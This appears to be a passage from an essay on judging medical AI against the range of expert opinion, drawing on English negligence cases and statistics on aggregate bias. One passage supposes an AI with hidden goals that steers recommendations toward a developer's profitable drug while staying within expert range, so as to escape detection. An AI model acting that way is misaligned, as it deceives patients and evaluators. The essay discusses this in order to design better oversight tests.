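The main argument for the criterion is that evaluators should be modest. If two competent radiologists disagree about a biopsy and no further test can settle it, an evaluator who marks one of them wrong is only adding a third opinion.

People also accept this standard for professionals. Patients don't expect every doctor to give the same advice, and it would be odd to hold an AI to a stricter one on questions where we let doctors differ.

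Evaluators can also check whether an AI stays inside the range of expert opinion. They can give a panel of experts the same cases as the AI and set the pass mark in advance, whereas there is no agreed procedure for finding out whether an AI has good values. Even a crude version of this test would detect an AI that recommended a treatment no doctor would consider.

These are good reasons not to penalise an answer for siding with a minority of experts, but weaker reasons to call an AI aligned because each of its answers has some expert support. We let doctors side with a minority partly because there are other safeguards: they have passed exams, their colleagues see their work, and patients can sue them.

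### How the courts have used the same standard

English courts have applied a version of the range criterion to doctors for nearly 70 years, and have limited it twice. It comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a 1957 case about electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to trigger a seizure. Bolam's doctor did not give him a muscle relaxant, restrain him or warn him of the risks, and Bolam fractured both sides of his pelvis, according to *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, an article by MDDUS, which defends UK doctors in legal disputes. In *A responsible body of medical men*, MDDUS recounts that the expert witnesses disagreed. One psychiatrist called the lack of restraint "foolhardy" and always warned patients, while several others thought a warning unnecessary and approved of what the doctor had done.

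The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. A later case confirmed that a judge can't find a doctor negligent just because the judge prefers one respectable body of opinion to another.

The first limit came in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, sets out the facts. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Staff called a doctor twice, but nobody came, and he later suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. A breathing tube would have prevented this. The health authority accepted that the doctor should have come or sent someone, but she said she would not have inserted a tube even if she had come. Five experts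 testified that any competent doctor would have inserted one, and three testified that doing so would have been inappropriate. The trial judge saw force in the argument that leaving the tube out was neither logical nor reasonable, but he did not think he could substitute his own view for the experts', and the family lost.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld this result but ruled that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, giving the judgment, expected courts to do so very rarely. The exception didn't help the Bolithos, partly because inserting the tube meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, which is itself risky. Lord Browne-Wilkinson contrasted their case with *Hucks v Cole*, in which a doctor had not given penicillin to a patient whose skin infection could lead to blood poisoning. Several distinguished doctors said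 they would have done the same, but the court found no good reason to take a grave risk that was cheap and easy to avoid.

So the courts give more weight to whether a view is defensible than to how many experts hold it. *The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that this still lets the profession judge itself. Five experts shared the trial judge's doubts, and in any other kind of case he could have chosen between the competing witnesses. Australian courts go further and don't treat professional opinion as decisive, even on questions of treatment.

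The second limit concerns what doctors tell their patients. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal to the UK Supreme Court that also changed the law in England. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention this because she thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was against their interests. The baby suffered injuries that a caesarean would have prevented. The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

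The court's reasoning applies directly to decisions that depend on values. Doctors can judge how likely and how serious a complication is, but the patient should decide whether to run the risk, and may have reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. The court argued that if professional practice determined what patients were told, the law would approve differences in disclosure that came from doctors' views of how much respect they owe patients rather than from medical science. An AI that did not disclose the risk could have stayed within the range of professional practice and still failed the patient.

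The court drew the boundary more exactly in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). The family of a man who had died of a heart condition argued unsuccessfully that his doctor should have told him about drugs such as ibuprofen, which she had not thought appropriate for him. The court's press summary gives the example of a doctor who considers only four of ten possible treatments reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling out the other six, she need not mention them, but she must explain all four to the patient. So the profession still decides which options are reasonable, and the patient chooses among them. The family's lawyers objected that deciding what is suitable already involves a value judgment. They have a point, since a doctor might rule out a treatment because of a side effect that the patient would gladly accept.

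A negligence case usually concerns one patient, so a court rarely has to consider a doctor's decisions as a whole. Doing so matters much more for an AI that makes thousands of decisions.

### How acceptable answers add up

Suppose doctors decide how many days of sick leave patients should have after an operation. For any one patient, their answers average 10 days with a standard deviation of 2. A machine always gives 12. If the doctors' answers follow a normal curve, about one in six of them would give at least 12 days, so none of the machine's answers is extreme on its own. The machine is also close enough to pass a test of average agreement, by the earlier calculation with squared distances.

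Over 100 such patients, the machine's average is still 2 days above the doctors'. How unusual this is depends on why the doctors differ. If each doctor's departures from the average are independent from one patient to the next, they mostly cancel out, and the doctors' averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2 days. The machine is then ten standard deviations away, further than any real doctor would be.

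But some doctors may be generous with everyone, and a stable leaning of this kind doesn't cancel out. Let r be the share of the variance that comes from stable leanings and n the number of cases. For a machine that is always one standard deviation to one side:

distance of the machine's average = 1 / √(r + (1 − r) / n)

With 100 cases, the results are:

| Share of variance from stable leanings | Standard deviation of doctors' averages | Machine's distance in standard deviations |
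|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 days | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 days | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 days | 1.4 |
| 0.78 | 1.77 days | 1.1 |

If half the variance is stable, the machine is more generous than about 92% of doctors, which is unusual but not unheard of. Testing more cases wouldn't make it stand out, because its distance can't exceed 1.42 at that value of r.

The 2006 nodule experiment found roughly the share in the last row for volumes, leaving aside the drawing tools. There, a machine with a strong leaning would look like an ordinary radiologist. The physicians in the HealthBench analysis differed much less in overall strictness, so the same leaning would be easier to detect among them.

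Some leanings don't show up in an overall average. Suppose the machine gives 12 days to 50 patients with office jobs and 8 days to 50 with manual jobs, although doctors would give both groups 10 on average. Its overall average matches the doctors', but its averages for the two groups differ by 4 days. If half the doctors' variance is stable, the difference between the two groups has a standard deviation of only 0.28 days from doctor to doctor, because a doctor's general generosity raises both averages equally and cancels out. The machine's 4-day difference is then about 14 standard deviations from the doctors' average difference of zero. So comparing groups can expose a leaning even when experts have strong habits, provided the habits apply to both groups equally.

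An AI can also serve someone's interests while staying within the range of expert opinion. Suppose two drugs are equally defensible, doctors choose each of them half the time, and the AI's developer earns money from one. An AI that always recommends that drug never leaves the range. A test for patterns across many recommendations could easily catch this, since a fair coin would favour that drug at least 65 times in 100 only about 0.2% of the time. But the evaluator has to know which drug makes money for the developer, or think to ask. This is a serious weakness in a test of alignment, because an AI with the wrong goals could pursue them only where experts accept more than one answer.

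### What a profession loses when one system replaces it

A leaning that is harmless in one doctor can matter a great deal in a system that every hospital uses. The doctor who is more generous than 92% of colleagues sees a small share of patients, and other doctors lean the other way. If the machine replaced all the doctors, average sick leave would rise by 2 days.

Uniformity also changes how errors are spread. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same unusual condition and each doctor has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong treatment. If the doctors err independently, usually between 80 and 120 patients will get the wrong treatment. If a single system treats all the patients and has a 10% chance of being wrong about the condition, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 get the wrong treatment and a 90% chance that none do.

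Second opinions also lose much of their value when they come from the same AI system. If the system and each doctor are wrong 10% of the time, two independent doctors would both be wrong 1% of the time, while asking the system twice would still leave a 10% chance of error. Real doctors share training and guidelines, so their errors overlap and the real gap is smaller. But when doctors practise differently, the profession can also compare their results and find out who was right, which may be impossible if every hospital follows one system.

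Using one system also has benefits, because similar patients get similar treatment and developers can correct a known mistake everywhere at once. The system may also be better than most doctors. If its chance of being wrong about the condition is 2% instead of 10%, the expected number of patients harmed falls from 100 to 20, although there is still a 2% chance of harming all 1,000. Whether the lower expected harm justifies that risk depends partly on how quickly anyone would notice the mistake.

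An AI that matched the whole distribution of expert answers would preserve some variety, but only by choosing among the answers at random, and a decision such as whether to call a user's sister shouldn't be made at random. It is better to preserve variety that someone has chosen, for example by letting patients state their preferences or by using systems that different teams have built independently. Using separate systems helps only if they don't learn the same mistakes from the same data.

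The range of expert opinion may also narrow over time. Doctors who work with an AI every day could come to answer as it does, and a new panel recruited from them would then agree closely with the AI. Answers collected before the AI came into use would be a more independent comparison, but they would gradually go out of date.

### When the experts are wrong

An AI can also leave the range of expert opinion because it is right and the experts are wrong. A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how large the gap between them can be. In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the diagnostician starts with a short summary of a real case, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" supplies answers from the full case record, or a realistic made-up result if the record lacks one. A judge then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the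 known answer, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | Microsoft's AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians worked alone, so a team of specialists might have done better on the hard cases. Still, if the AI is right in 83% of cases and physicians average 36%, then on average the AI is right and a physician wrong in at least 47% of cases. An AI that always agreed with that physician would get those cases wrong.

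Whether the range criterion would penalise the AI depends on how the physicians' errors overlap. Suppose a panel has five physicians, each right 36% of the time. If their successes were independent, at least one would give the correct diagnosis in 89% of cases, so the AI could usually be right without leaving the range. If all five were right on the same cases, the correct diagnosis would be outside the range in the other 64%.

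A test of average agreement might even favour the AI. If correct diagnoses are independent and wrong ones never match, two physicians agree in only 13% of cases, while the AI and a physician agree in 30%. The AI would score badly if the physicians tended to make the same wrong diagnosis. The criterion therefore does the most harm when the experts share a bias, which is also when a more accurate AI would be most useful.

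These cases have an answer key, so evaluators don't need a panel to score them. The study makes it more plausible that an AI could also be better than experts where there is no key. Some of its best answers might then look like errors. But the result doesn't show that any particular outlying answer is right. Questions of value are harder still, because no later test could show that the AI was right, and it would have to persuade people by argument.

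### Can the criterion be repaired?

Hard limits can rule out decisions that no panel should be able to approve. Since *Montgomery*, doctors can't defend hiding a material risk by showing that their colleagues hide it too. Similarly, developers could forbid an AI to deceive a patient, whatever the experts say. Evaluators should count breaches of such limits separately, since good answers elsewhere don't make up for them. If an AI breaks no limits in 300 relevant cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it breaks them in less than about 1% of such cases. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a breach.

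A limit simple enough to check automatically will also sometimes give the wrong answer, so it makes sense to have few of them. Even the duty to disclose has exceptions, such as when a patient is unconscious and needs urgent treatment, or when the information would seriously damage the patient's health. The court refused to define a material risk as a percentage, because how much a risk matters depends on the patient's life and alternatives. Someone also has to write the limits, which raises the same question of authority as choosing a panel.

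Tests on the pattern of an AI's decisions are the best protection against leanings that add up across cases. They need many experts to judge the same cases, because evaluators have to know how much the experts' own averages vary. With three experts, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of those averages runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With 20 experts, it runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate.

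Evaluators should also decide in advance which patterns to test, such as the AI's overall leaning, differences between groups of patients, and choices that benefit the developer. If they run 20 unplanned comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about one false alarm even from an ordinary AI.

Requiring reasons would serve the same purpose as the requirement of logic in *Bolitho*. In the *McCulloch* case, the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, argued that a doctor must use logical steps to decide which treatments are reasonable and "has to show her workings". In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) likewise call for benchmarks that assess clinical reasoning and the safety of the process as well as the final output. Reasons help an evaluator distinguish a considered minority view from a mistake that happens to match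 one.

A convincing explanation may have little to do with how the AI reached its answer. Evaluators can partly check this by changing the fact the explanation relies on. If an AI advises against a biopsy and gives a nodule's lack of growth as its reason, its advice should change, or at least become less confident, when the record is edited to show growth. Judges hesitate to overrule doctors on medical questions, but evaluators can be less deferential because their team can include people who know the field.

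The range of expert opinion is more useful for choosing which answers people should review than for deciding whether an AI passes. When the AI gives a diagnosis that nobody on the panel gave, a reviewer can look for a biopsy, a later outcome or a finding that the panel overlooked. For a decision about values, the reviewer can ask whether the people affected would accept it. The original panel should not do the review, because they might reject a correct answer for the same reason they missed it. If the AI is already in use, it should wait for this review before acting on an answer outside the range, unless the delay would be more dangerous than a mistake.

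Reviewing only the answers outside the expert range would miss every mistake that the AI shares with the experts. Suppose 50 of an AI's 1,000 answers fall outside the range. An evaluator could review all 50, plus a random 5% of the other 950, or about 48 more. If a tenth of the answers inside the range are wrong, that sample will typically contain about five mistakes. This is enough to reveal a problem, but the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so measuring the error rate precisely would take a much larger sample. The reviewers also need evidence that the experts lacked, or they will probably approve the same mistakes.
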